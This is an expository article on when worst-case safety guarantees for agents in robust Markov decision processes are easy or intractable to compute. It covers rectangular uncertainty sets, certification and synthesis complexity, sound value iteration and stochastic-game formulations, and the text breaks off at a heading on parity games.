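# When worst-case safety guarantees for sequential agents become computationally intractable

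## What a worst-case guarantee asserts, and what "intractable" means

Robust sequential decision-making is the study of agents that act over many steps in an environment whose behaviour nobody knows exactly. For example, an inventory manager reorders stock without knowing the true pattern of demand, and a robot crosses a building without knowing how often each door sticks. A worst-case guarantee is a promise about the outcome that holds however the environment behaves, within stated limits. Computing one can take hardly more computation than ordinary planning, or it can become impractical for every known algorithm as the problem grows. The difficulty is determined mostly by how the unknown quantities depend on one another.

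### Models, policies and values

The standard model for sequential agents is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), trace it to the late 1940s and 1950s, when people used it for operations problems such as managing stock. An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move, a distribution over starting states and a table P of transition probabilities. The entry P(s, a, s′) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The model assumes that this chance depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s.

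A policy π is the rule for choosing the agent's action. In general, the choice can depend on the whole history of the run and can be random. Under a memoryless policy, it depends only on the current state, and under a deterministic policy, it is always the same in the same situation. In Grand-Clément's hospital example, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, a randomised policy is hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out.

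There are two common ways to score a policy. The discounted value adds up the expected rewards and gives later ones less weight:

V(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance, at each step, that the run ends with no further reward. Formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software, more often uses the reachability probability, the chance that the run ever enters a target state such as "delivered" or "crashed". If the target is bad, the score is the chance of never entering it, so a higher score is always better. V(π, P) can stand for either measure.

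When P is known, all this is easy to compute. The discounted value of a memoryless policy is the solution to a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, and a linear program finds the best policy.

### A guarantee over a set of models

In practice P comes from data, and the data are finite. A policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under slightly different ones, because the value depends on the entries of P in a complicated way. The robust approach replaces the single table by an uncertainty set U, which contains every table that remains plausible. A simple choice is to let each transition probability range within some ε of its estimate, with a smaller ε for transitions that the data cover well. The robust value of a policy is then its value under the worst table in the set:

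robust value of π = min over P in U of V(π, P)

If U is closed and bounded, the discounted value has a minimum over U because it varies continuously with P. A reachability probability can jump when a transition probability falls to zero, so there may be no model in U that attains the worst case. "Min" then means the greatest lower bound. One usually imagines an opponent, called nature, who sees the policy and picks the worst model in U. A policy is safe at level τ if its robust value is at least τ.

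The guarantee is that the policy achieves at least τ if the true model lies in U. It doesn't cover models outside U. When U is built from random data, it may miss the true model. If the procedure that builds U captures the true model 95 per cent of the time, then a policy optimised against U achieves its guaranteed value at least 95 per cent of the time, which Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how large τ is and how well U was chosen, and computation can help only with τ.

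Operations researchers and others have studied robust MDPs since at least 1973, and the field has been active since the mid-2000s. They usually study them for the reason given above, which is that they have too little data about a system that somebody has to run anyway.

Certification and synthesis are separate computational tasks. Certification, usually called "policy evaluation" in the literature on robust MDPs, means checking whether a given policy's robust value reaches τ. Synthesis means finding a policy whose robust value reaches τ, or one with the highest robust value. Grand-Clément proves that a policy with the highest robust discounted value always exists, though it may have to depend on the history. Synthesis looks harder because it seems to include certification as a step. Both tasks are easy for an MDP with one known model and hard for some uncertainty sets.

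### Two gates and a detour

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two roads. The first has two gates, and the agent succeeds only if both open. For any fixed p, the gates open independently, one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Nobody knows p exactly, only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The second road is a detour on which the agent succeeds with probability 0.2, regardless of p.

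As an MDP this has a start state, a state for each gate, a goal and a failure state. The only real choice is at the start. The score is the probability of reaching the goal, so the policy "take the gates" has value

V = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The value peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls as p moves away from 0.5, so the worst cases are the two ends of the interval, p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. At either end the agent succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the robust value of the gates. The robust value of the detour is 0.2.

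If the required success probability is 0.22, certification accepts the gate policy and rejects the detour, and synthesis returns the gate policy. If the requirement is 0.245, no policy meets it. Even choosing a road at random at the fork doesn't help, because at p = 0.4 any mixture of the two roads succeeds with probability between 0.2 and 0.24. Someone who planned with the single estimate p = 0.5 would have promised 0.25, which is 0.01 too high if p is actually at either end of its range.

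The loss is so small because both gates depend on the same unknown p, and any value of p that makes the first gate worse makes the second better. Uncertainty is called coupled, or non-rectangular, when the unknown probabilities at different states are linked in this way. Much of the tractable theory instead assumes (s,a)-rectangularity, which means that the worst-case probabilities for each state and action can be chosen separately.

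All this assumes static nature, which fixes one p before the run. Dynamic nature may choose p again at every step. It would set p = 0.4 at the first gate and p = 0.6 at the second, so each gate would open with probability 0.4 and the agent would get through with probability 0.16, the same as if the gates were treated as independent. Static nature is the right model if p describes how the gates were built, because p then stays the same during the run. If p drifts, or if somebody may tamper with the mechanism during the run, the agent needs protection against dynamic nature.

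Dynamic nature can always repeat its first choice, so it does at least as much damage as static nature. A bound that holds against the dynamic opponent therefore also holds against the static one. This is a typical sound relaxation, meaning an easier problem whose "safe" answers are always correct. A sound method never declares an unsafe policy safe, and a complete method recognises every safe policy. The gap between the true robust value and the lower figure that a sound method reports is the method's conservatism, here 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. A method that only tries a few values of p can instead overestimate the robust value. Each trial gives an upper bound on that value, so the method may miss the worst p and declare an unsafe policy safe. A safety guarantee must be sound, and much of the work on hard uncertainty sets trades completeness for speed.

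### Complexity classes in plain words

Minimising p(1 − p) over an interval takes one line of algebra, but a problem with a thousand states and a hundred shared parameters requires an algorithm. Complexity theory studies how that algorithm's running time must grow with the size of the input, which is the number of symbols needed to write down the MDP, the uncertainty set and the threshold.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size. People treat P as the formal counterpart of "tractable", though it is slightly too broad, since a running time of n⁵⁰ is also polynomial.

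NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the answer to "Can the gate policy's success probability fall below 0.245?" is yes, and we can prove it by setting p = 0.4 and multiplying. In a large problem, finding such a number may be laborious, but checking it is quick. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind. The answer to "Is the gate policy safe at level 0.245?" is no, and the same p = 0.4 proves it.

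Certification tends to fall in coNP because one bad model is enough to refute a safety claim, while confirming the claim requires an argument that covers every model in the set. In the gate example, the formula 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² covers the whole interval, but a large problem is not guaranteed to have a comparably short argument.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. coNP-hardness is defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP. Grand-Clément states that for general convex uncertainty sets, it is NP-hard to decide whether some model brings a policy's value down to c or below, even when the policy is fixed, memoryless and deterministic. Deciding whether every model keeps the value above c, as a worst-case safety guarantee requires, is therefore coNP-hard. Both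 problems are hard even though convexity usually makes optimisation easy.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding who wins a game with many alternating moves. To win, a player must have a good reply to every move the opponent could make, at every turn. A computer can explore the whole tree of possible moves while storing only one line of play at a time.

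The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, is a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. Its basic problem is to decide whether a list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The gate example has this form, since the policy fails at level τ if and only if some real p satisfies 0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.6 and p(1 − p) < τ. Such problems are not known to be in NP in general, because a real solution may have no short exact description that could serve as a proof. Grand-Clément gives a robust MDP with two states, two actions, a discount factor of 1/2 and an uncertainty set whose constraints involve only integers, in which the best memoryless policy takes one of its actions with probability √3 − 1, an irrational number of about 0.732. Larger instances can require roots of polynomials of arbitrarily high degree, and nobody knows a general way to turn such solutions into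 the short, quickly checkable proofs that NP requires.

Two qualifications apply to every hardness result of this sort. The first is that it concerns the worst instances. A proof that certification is NP-hard rules out an algorithm that is fast on every input (under the assumption in the next paragraph), but there may still be algorithms that are fast on nearly all the inputs that matter in practice. The two-gate problem, for example, belongs to a hard family but is easy to solve by hand. Hardness means we can't be sure in advance that the computation will finish in a reasonable time on every input.

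The other qualification is that the results assume P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP or coNP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Almost nobody expects this, but nobody has ruled it out. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, several of them central to theoretical computer science. None of these brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarked in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

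### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems but leaves open how much slower than polynomial the algorithms must be. For a quarter of a century, researchers addressed this with a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

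The hypothesis is false. The refutation came out on 26 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published a separate one soon after. For k-SAT, where each clause has at most k parts, the new algorithm counts all satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for every fixed k. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is what ETH ruled out. OpenAI's proof in the proof-checking language Lean covers a slightly weaker bound, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026); that bound is still subexponential, so it refutes the hypothesis all the same. Shorter human-written proofs followed. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports one of 18 pages by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who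 worked with the help of ChatGPT.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of the algorithm, with a slightly weaker exponent, using only school algebra. Counting is easy when the variables fall into separate groups and no clause connects two of them, because one can count each group separately and multiply the results. Hard formulas don't separate this way, so the algorithm places the formula in a family that depends on a number T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and at certain other values of T it splits into small groups, apart from a few summary figures that the groups share. The total is a polynomial in T. Its values and rates of change at the values of T where the formula splits determine the whole polynomial, including its value at T = 0, which is the count for the original formula.

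Their example has two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the slope is −2, following the line back to T = 0 gives 5. Most of the work in the real algorithm is computing the rates of change and keeping the number of summary figures small.

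The faster 3-SAT algorithm does not affect NP-hardness results. An NP-hardness proof translates one problem into another and does not rely on ETH. It still implies that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, since the new running time for 3-SAT is far above any polynomial. The speed-up also does not carry over automatically to other hard problems. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Anyone trying to certify policies by translating the problem into 3-SAT would face the same obstacle. The algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log n, so a translation that multiplies the number of variables by more than this cancels the saving.

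Finer statements, such as "this problem needs time 2^(cn)", did lose their support. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that most of the loss can be repaired. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for formulas of length L and any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it. Suppose a translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into planning problems of size about s². ETH would have ruled out algorithms with running time 2^o(√L) for planning problems of size L. The older hypothesis still rules out 2^(L^(0.49)), and likewise for any exponent below one half. The difference is negligible for someone deciding whether to attempt an exact certificate on a large model.

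The new algorithm is also far from practical. The exponent in its bound is, up to a constant, n divided by (√log n) / (log log n). With natural logarithms, that divisor is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables, so even a modest hidden constant cancels the gain. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in the algorithm's paper that the version attaining the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima found that the proved running time drops below 2ⁿ only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store a formula of either size.

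## Uncertainty that is independent at each state and action

Certification is coNP-hard for general convex uncertainty sets, but it takes polynomial time for a large family of (s,a)-rectangular sets. U is (s,a)-rectangular if each pair of a state s and an action a has its own set U(s, a) of distributions over next states, and U contains every table built by taking one distribution from each of these sets.

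A set U has this property exactly when copying any rows from one table in U into another always gives a table in U, where a row is the distribution for one state and action. The two gates with a shared p fail this test, because copying a row can produce a table in which both gates open with probability 0.4, which no single p allows. If each gate had its own unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the set would pass and the robust value would drop to 0.16, the figure for dynamic nature. Independence is a natural assumption when the data for each row come from separate trials, for example when engineers test each door of a building separately.

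### The robust Bellman equation

Two foundational papers appeared in 2005, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Both extend dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

Fix a memoryless deterministic policy and let a be its action in state s. Under a known table P, the value from s is

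v_P(s) = Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v_P(s′)]

with the sum running over next states s′. Nature wants to make this small. P enters twice, once through the row for the current step and once through v_P(s′), which depends on every row the agent may use later. If v(s) is the lowest value nature can force from s, we would like to split the two:

v(s) = min over q in U(s, a) of Σ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

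Here the minimum over later rows has moved inside the sum, so each future state has its own worst-case value. For any uncertainty set, this change can lower the result but never raise it, because it lets nature choose a different table for each future state. The result stays the same only if a single table in U is worst for all states at once. With independent rows, such a table always exists and can be built by solving the equation and combining the minimising q for each state. With the shared p, no such table exists, and the equation gives 0.16 instead of the true robust value of 0.24.

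If the policy picks its action at random, independence also lets the minimum move inside the sum over actions, since each action has its own set. The policy's value at s is then a weighted average of one worst-case number per action. An average can't exceed the largest of these numbers, so the agent may as well pick the best action outright. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

v*(s) = max over a, min over q in U(s, a), of Σ q(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v*(s′)]

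To see that the equation has exactly one solution, let T be the operation that takes a list of values v and returns the right-hand side for every state. Let v and w be two lists that differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed a and q, replacing v by w changes the sum by at most γd, because the probabilities in q add up to 1. When every number in a collection changes by at most γd, so do the smallest and the largest, so Tv and Tw still differ by at most γd after the minimum over q and the maximum over a. T is therefore a γ-contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. Value iteration applies T repeatedly to any starting list, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

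The solution v* is the best robust value, and a memoryless deterministic policy achieves it. Let P* be the table of minimising rows at v*, and let π* take a maximising action in each state. P* belongs to U because the rows can be chosen independently. In the ordinary MDP with table P*, v* satisfies the usual Bellman equation, so no policy earns more than v* in that MDP, even one that randomises or remembers the whole run. Hence no policy can guarantee more than v* over all of U. The policy π* guarantees v* because v* solves the fixed-policy equation for π*. Grand-Clément points out that this argument doesn't need the sets U(s, a) to be convex, so it still holds if, for example, a door can stick either 10 or 30 per cent of the time but at no rate in between.

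The same reasoning shows why static and dynamic nature give the same value. Against a fixed memoryless policy, nature faces an MDP whose states are the pairs (s, a), whose actions are the distributions in U(s, a), and whose reward is the agent's loss. Memory brings no advantage in an MDP, so nature can do no better than choose the same distribution each time a pair comes up, which static nature can also do. A policy with memory may do worse against dynamic nature than against static nature, because it can behave differently on a second visit to a state, but it can't guarantee more than v* against either.

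Independence is also close to necessary. The contraction proof doesn't rely on independence, so the equation also has a unique solution for coupled sets. But Grand-Clément proves that this solution equals the best robust value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if U is (s,a)-rectangular, or becomes so when we add all weighted averages of its tables.

### Nature's step

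Each round of value iteration solves the inner minimisation once for every state and action. The objective is linear in q, and the amount of computation each minimisation needs depends on the shape of U(s, a).

The simplest case is an interval for each probability. Suppose an action has three possible successors worth 10, 5 and 0, including reward and discount, and their probabilities lie in [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4]. Nature first gives each successor its lower limit, which leaves 0.6 to distribute, starting with the worst successor. The successor worth 0 takes 0.3, which brings it to its upper limit, and the successor worth 5 takes the other 0.3. The resulting probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the expected value is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Once the successors are sorted by value, this takes a single pass.

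An L1 ball contains the distributions whose absolute differences from an estimate add up to at most a given radius. If the estimate is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), worth 5.5, and the radius is 0.2, nature moves half the radius, 0.1, from the best successor to the worst and gets (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), worth 4.5. If the best successor runs out of probability, nature takes the rest from the next best. The worst case is harder to compute for weighted L1 balls, in which changing some probabilities uses up more of the radius than changing others. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives algorithms that compute the robust Bellman update for them in quasi-linear time, close to the linear time of an update with known probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the new methods were many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a general linear-programming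 solver.

A KL ball limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q(s′) log(q(s′)/q̂(s′)) from the estimate q̂. Nature multiplies each estimated probability by exp(−z/λ), where z is the successor's worth, and rescales so that the total is 1. The number λ controls the strength of the distortion, and a bisection search finds the λ that puts the result on the edge of the ball. If the ball is large enough, nature moves all the probability to the worst successor. For the same estimate and a radius of about 0.029, the three factors are 0.5625, 0.75 and 1, and the result is again (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Because the calculation involves exponentials and logarithms, a computer can usually only approximate the answer, though to any precision.

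A polytope is a set described by linear inequalities, such as "the first successor is at least twice as likely as the second". Sorting is no longer enough for these sets, so nature solves a small linear program with one variable per successor. If the input lists the polytope's corners instead, nature can try each one, but the list of corners may be exponentially longer than the list of inequalities, even for intervals. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, AAAI 2025) proves that nature's step takes polynomially many operations for polytopes in either form and for Lp balls, which include L1 and Euclidean balls.

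### Certification in P, synthesis in NP

Value iteration approaches v* but may never reach it, and deciding whether a value is at least τ may require the exact number. For polytopes given by inequalities, the usual input in practice, the exact complexity was open until Suilen and Pérez (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that certifying a memoryless policy is in P for discounted values.

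Their proof turns certification into a linear program. The robust value of a policy π is the largest list v that satisfies

v(s) ≤ Σ q(s′) [r(s, π(s), s′) + γ v(s′)] for every state s and every q in U(s, π(s))

These constraints are linear in v, but there are infinitely many of them. The interval example shows how to replace them with finitely many. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the expected value 10q₁ + 5q₂ equals 5 + 5q₁ − 5q₃. Because q₁ ≥ 0.2 and q₃ ≤ 0.4, it is at least 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 for every distribution in the set. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the bound for any polytope can be derived this way, by adding suitable multiples of the inequalities that define it. Suilen and Pérez therefore add the multipliers to the program as unknowns, and the solver finds them together with v. If each set has at most m inequalities, the final program has at most (m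 + 1)|S| variables and (2m + 1)|S| constraints, where |S| is the number of states. A safe policy thus has a short proof of its safety, but nobody knows how to provide such a proof for general coupled sets.

The same approach doesn't give a linear program of this size for synthesis, because the agent may choose among actions. This means v(s) has to satisfy the constraints of at least one action, and that condition is generally not convex. Grand-Clément writes synthesis as a linear program, but with a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy, and ten states with three actions each already give 59,049 policies. Synthesis is still in NP, because a good memoryless deterministic policy is a short proof that the linear program above can check in polynomial time. Whether synthesis is in P is open, and a polynomial-time algorithm would also settle an old question about parity games,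 a class of two-player games.

Robust policy iteration solves the synthesis problem exactly. It starts from any policy, computes its robust value with the linear program, uses nature's step to find states where another action is better, and switches to that action there. It repeats this until no switch helps. Suilen and Pérez give a polynomial bound on its running time for a fixed discount factor γ. The bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − γ), so it is no longer polynomial when γ is part of the input and can be extremely close to 1.

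Policy iteration needs few rounds in practice. Suilen and Pérez tested it on robust MDPs used to measure how differently two states of a small grid game behave, with γ = 0.9. For their model with 10,000 states and four actions, the theoretical limit is about 60 billion rounds, but policy iteration needed seven or eight. It took 392 seconds on average, compared with 5,298 seconds for value iteration with upper and lower bounds. Memory is the bottleneck because each round solves one large linear program for the whole model. With 160,000 states, the solver used up the machine's 32 gigabytes during the first evaluation, and value iteration hit the two-hour time limit.

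An interval Markov chain is the special case with one action per state and an interval for each transition probability. The agent has no choices to make, so the only remaining problem is certification, which earlier work had already shown to be in P using a linear program. Suilen and Pérez generalise that result.

Many safety requirements concern whole runs rather than accumulated rewards, for example "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the exit without ever entering a restricted room". Such requirements are often written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013), Puggelli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of convex, independent uncertainty sets, these requirements can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the model. For intervals, the best earlier upper bound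 was coNP. Their method checks that the requirement holds for every policy and every model, so a single convex program can find the worst combination of the two. Finding one policy that meets the requirement under every model is a different problem, because the policy is chosen to satisfy the requirement while the model is chosen to violate it.

### When value iteration may stop

Linear programs for whole models need a lot of memory, so software for large models mostly uses value iteration. For discounted values, stopping once a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ) guarantees an error of at most ε. If one round changes every value by at most δ, later rounds change it by at most γδ, γ²δ and so on, so the values at the start of that round were within δ/(1 − γ) of v*. With γ = 0.99, this test is a hundred times stricter than stopping once no value changes by more than ε.

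The naive test can fail badly for reachability probabilities, which have no discount factor. Suppose a robot waits in a corridor. At each step it crashes with a probability between 1 and 3 in ten million, leaves safely with a probability of 1 in ten million, and otherwise keeps waiting. In the worst case crashing is three times as likely as leaving, so the robot eventually crashes with probability 0.75. Value iteration starts from a crash probability of 0, and its first round raises this to 0.0000003. If ε = 0.000001, this change is small enough to pass the naive test, so the program stops and reports a crash probability of 0.0000003 instead of 0.75.

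Starting from 0, value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. The guarantee still holds if the target is good, such as reaching the exit, but if the target is a crash, the underestimate understates the danger. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that two tools for interval models, the model checker PRISM and the package IntervalMDP.jl, use unsound stopping rules. Haddad and Monmege had shown in 2018 that PRISM's rule can end the computation at a wrong value.

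A sound solver keeps two lists, L and U, with the true value always between them, and stops when they are within ε of each other. Anyone who only wants to know whether the crash probability stays below a threshold can stop as soon as U is below that threshold. In the corridor example, U starts at 1, and the gap takes about 35 million rounds to shrink to one millionth.

Upper bounds can get stuck above the true value. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or exit for a reward of 1, so the true value is 1. If the upper bound starts at 2, each update compares 1 for exiting with the current bound of 2 for staying and keeps the larger, so the bound never falls. The problem comes from groups of states in which the agent can circulate forever without reward. The fix, already developed for ordinary MDPs, is to merge each such group into one state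 and delete the moves inside it. Both lists of bounds then converge to the true value.

Merging is safe if nature can change the probabilities of the successors but can't make any successor impossible. Meggendorfer and colleagues call this the Constant-Support Assumption. An interval such as [0, 0.1] violates it, because nature can set the probability to zero. Nature could then close the only way out of a group and trap the agent in part of it, so the states in the group may have different values. For polytopes, Meggendorfer and colleagues still give efficient two-sided algorithms for maximising total reward and for reaching a target at least expected cost. They know of no sound method for minimising total reward or for long-run averages that avoids an exponential blow-up, but they conjecture that one exists.

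### How fast sound solvers are

Meggendorfer and colleagues built a solver on these ideas and tested it on a desktop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their solver carries out nature's step directly on each uncertainty set, whereas a competing program by Chatterjee and colleagues first lists every corner of every set and builds an explicit game from them, which can take exponential space. For the long-run average reward on a 10-by-10 grid, the explicit method took 26 seconds and the new solver less than one. On a 15-by-15 grid, the explicit method exceeded its 15-minute limit, while the new solver took 2 seconds. The new solver took 12 seconds on a 100-by-100 grid. Part of the gap comes from the programming language (Java against Python) and the more compact input format, but the explicit program took 200 seconds just to build the game for a version of the largest grid.

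The comparison with PRISM shows how much extra computation soundness requires, since PRISM also uses value iteration but computes only one bound. All four models have interval uncertainty and total-reward objectives, and the new solver worked to a precision of one millionth.

| Model | States | Two-sided solver | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
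| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The sound solver took at most 2.2 times as long and was faster on two of the four models. The two programs agreed on the values, so PRISM's stopping rule did not produce wrong values on these inputs. The new solver also handled models with more than a million states in under a minute, and it supports Euclidean balls, which the other tools don't. These times are much shorter than those for policy iteration above, partly because the sets are simpler. In Suilen and Pérez's models, nature's step requires solving a linear program at every state and action, whereas for intervals it requires only a sort followed by one pass.

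## Planning against nature as a two-player game, and the cost of exact answers over long horizons

When the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular, robust planning can be written as a turn-based stochastic game, in which two players take turns and chance partly determines the outcome. In state s, the agent chooses an action a, which takes play to a position labelled (s, a). Nature then chooses a distribution q from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from q. The maximum and minimum in the robust Bellman equation correspond to the agent's and nature's choices, so the value of the game from s is the best robust value v*(s).

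If U(s, a) is a polytope, nature only needs to choose among its corners, because the expected value is linear in q and reaches its minimum at a corner. The earlier example with three successors and the intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4] has six corners, so nature has six moves at that position. The worst-case distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is one of them. The game is hardly larger than the robust MDP if the input lists the corners, but it can be exponentially larger if the input gives inequalities instead.

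Both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, so both answers to the synthesis question have short proofs. The proof of a "yes" is the agent's policy, as before. The proof of a "no" is a choice of one corner for every pair (s, a), which leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP whose best value a linear program can compute. Synthesis with listed corners is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, a bound that Suilen and Pérez take from earlier work on stochastic games. The proof of a "no" also works for sets given by inequalities, since the coordinates of a corner have only polynomially many digits. Synthesis for independent polytopes is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP and coNP would then be equal, which hardly anyone expects.

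### Linked actions can force the agent to randomise

In an s-rectangular set, nature picks all the rows for a state s together from a set U(s), and picks independently for different states. The rows for different actions in the same state may therefore depend on one another.

Suppose the two gates from the first example stand side by side, and the agent has one attempt at one of them. The left gate opens with probability p and the right gate with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent always goes left, the worst case is p = 0.4. If it always goes right, the worst case is p = 0.6. Either way it succeeds with probability 0.4. If it tosses a fair coin, it succeeds with probability

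½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5

for every p. No policy guarantees more, because at p = 0.5 both gates open half the time. Someone who treated the gates as independent would calculate a robust value of 0.4 and see no reason to toss a coin.

The coin helps only because nature must fix p before the coin lands. If nature could see which gate the agent had chosen, it would set p = 0.4 after "left" and p = 0.6 after "right", and the agent would be back at 0.4. An s-rectangular problem is therefore a concurrent stochastic game, in which the agent picks an action and nature picks a member of U(s) in each state, without either seeing the other's choice.

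When every U(s) is convex, a memoryless randomised policy is enough. With the two gates, nature can choose p = 0.5, so the agent has nothing to learn from repeated attempts. If p could only be 0.4 or 0.6, memory would help, because the agent could find out over several attempts which gate is better.

Certification remains easy. If the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a), its robust value is the largest list v that satisfies

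v(s) ≤ Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_s′ q_a(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

for every state s and every choice of rows q_a in U(s). With π fixed, these constraints are linear in v, and the duality argument from the (s,a)-rectangular case again turns them into a linear program of polynomial size.

In synthesis, π(s, a) is also unknown, so the constraints contain products of the unknowns π and v. Suilen and Pérez express the question as a sentence about real numbers: there exist π and v such that, for all rows in the uncertainty set, the constraints hold and v reaches the threshold. Algorithms can decide sentences of this form in polynomial space, so synthesis is in PSPACE. The NP argument fails because the best policy may have no short description, as in Grand-Clément's example with the probability √3 − 1.

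Duality gives a slightly better bound. It replaces "for all rows" with "there exists a list of multipliers", so the whole question becomes one of existence and belongs to ∃ℝ. A "no" answer is also an existence claim, because if no policy reaches the threshold, some single table in U keeps every policy below it. Exact discounted synthesis for convex s-rectangular polytopes is therefore in both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ, the corresponding class for "no" answers.

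### When the discount factor is part of the input

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent has to plan. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰ can be written in about 20 binary digits. If 1 − γ is the chance that the run ends at each step, an average run lasts about a million steps, or 29 hours for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the error by γ, so reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 14.5 million sweeps. The number of sweeps grows like 1/(1 − γ), which is exponential in the number of digits of γ. Each additional digit doubles it, and with 60 digits it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

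The counterpart of robust policy iteration for turn-based games is called strategy iteration. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that this takes at most

O( m/(1 − γ) · log( n/(1 − γ) ) )

rounds, where n is the number of positions and m the total number of moves. A round makes at least as much progress as a sweep of value iteration. After enough rounds the remaining error is so small that some action in the earlier policy can never return, and this can happen only once for each action. For fixed γ the algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on n and m, however many digits the probabilities have.

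The number m counts the corners of nature's polytopes, so it can be exponential when they are given by inequalities. Suilen and Pérez avoid this by computing nature's reply with a linear program, so their bound on the number of rounds involves only the agent's actions. In April 2026 their algorithm was not known to be strongly polynomial, because no strongly polynomial algorithm was known for linear programming. They remarked that a strongly polynomial evaluation step would be enough. In November 2026 OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, solving what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Robust policy iteration is therefore strongly polynomial for all polytopes when γ is fixed.

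When γ is part of the input, policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds. Hansen and colleagues cite constructions by Friedmann and Fearnley that show this. Linear programming can still solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, but nobody had found a compact linear program for the two-player version.

### Parity games as robust planning problems

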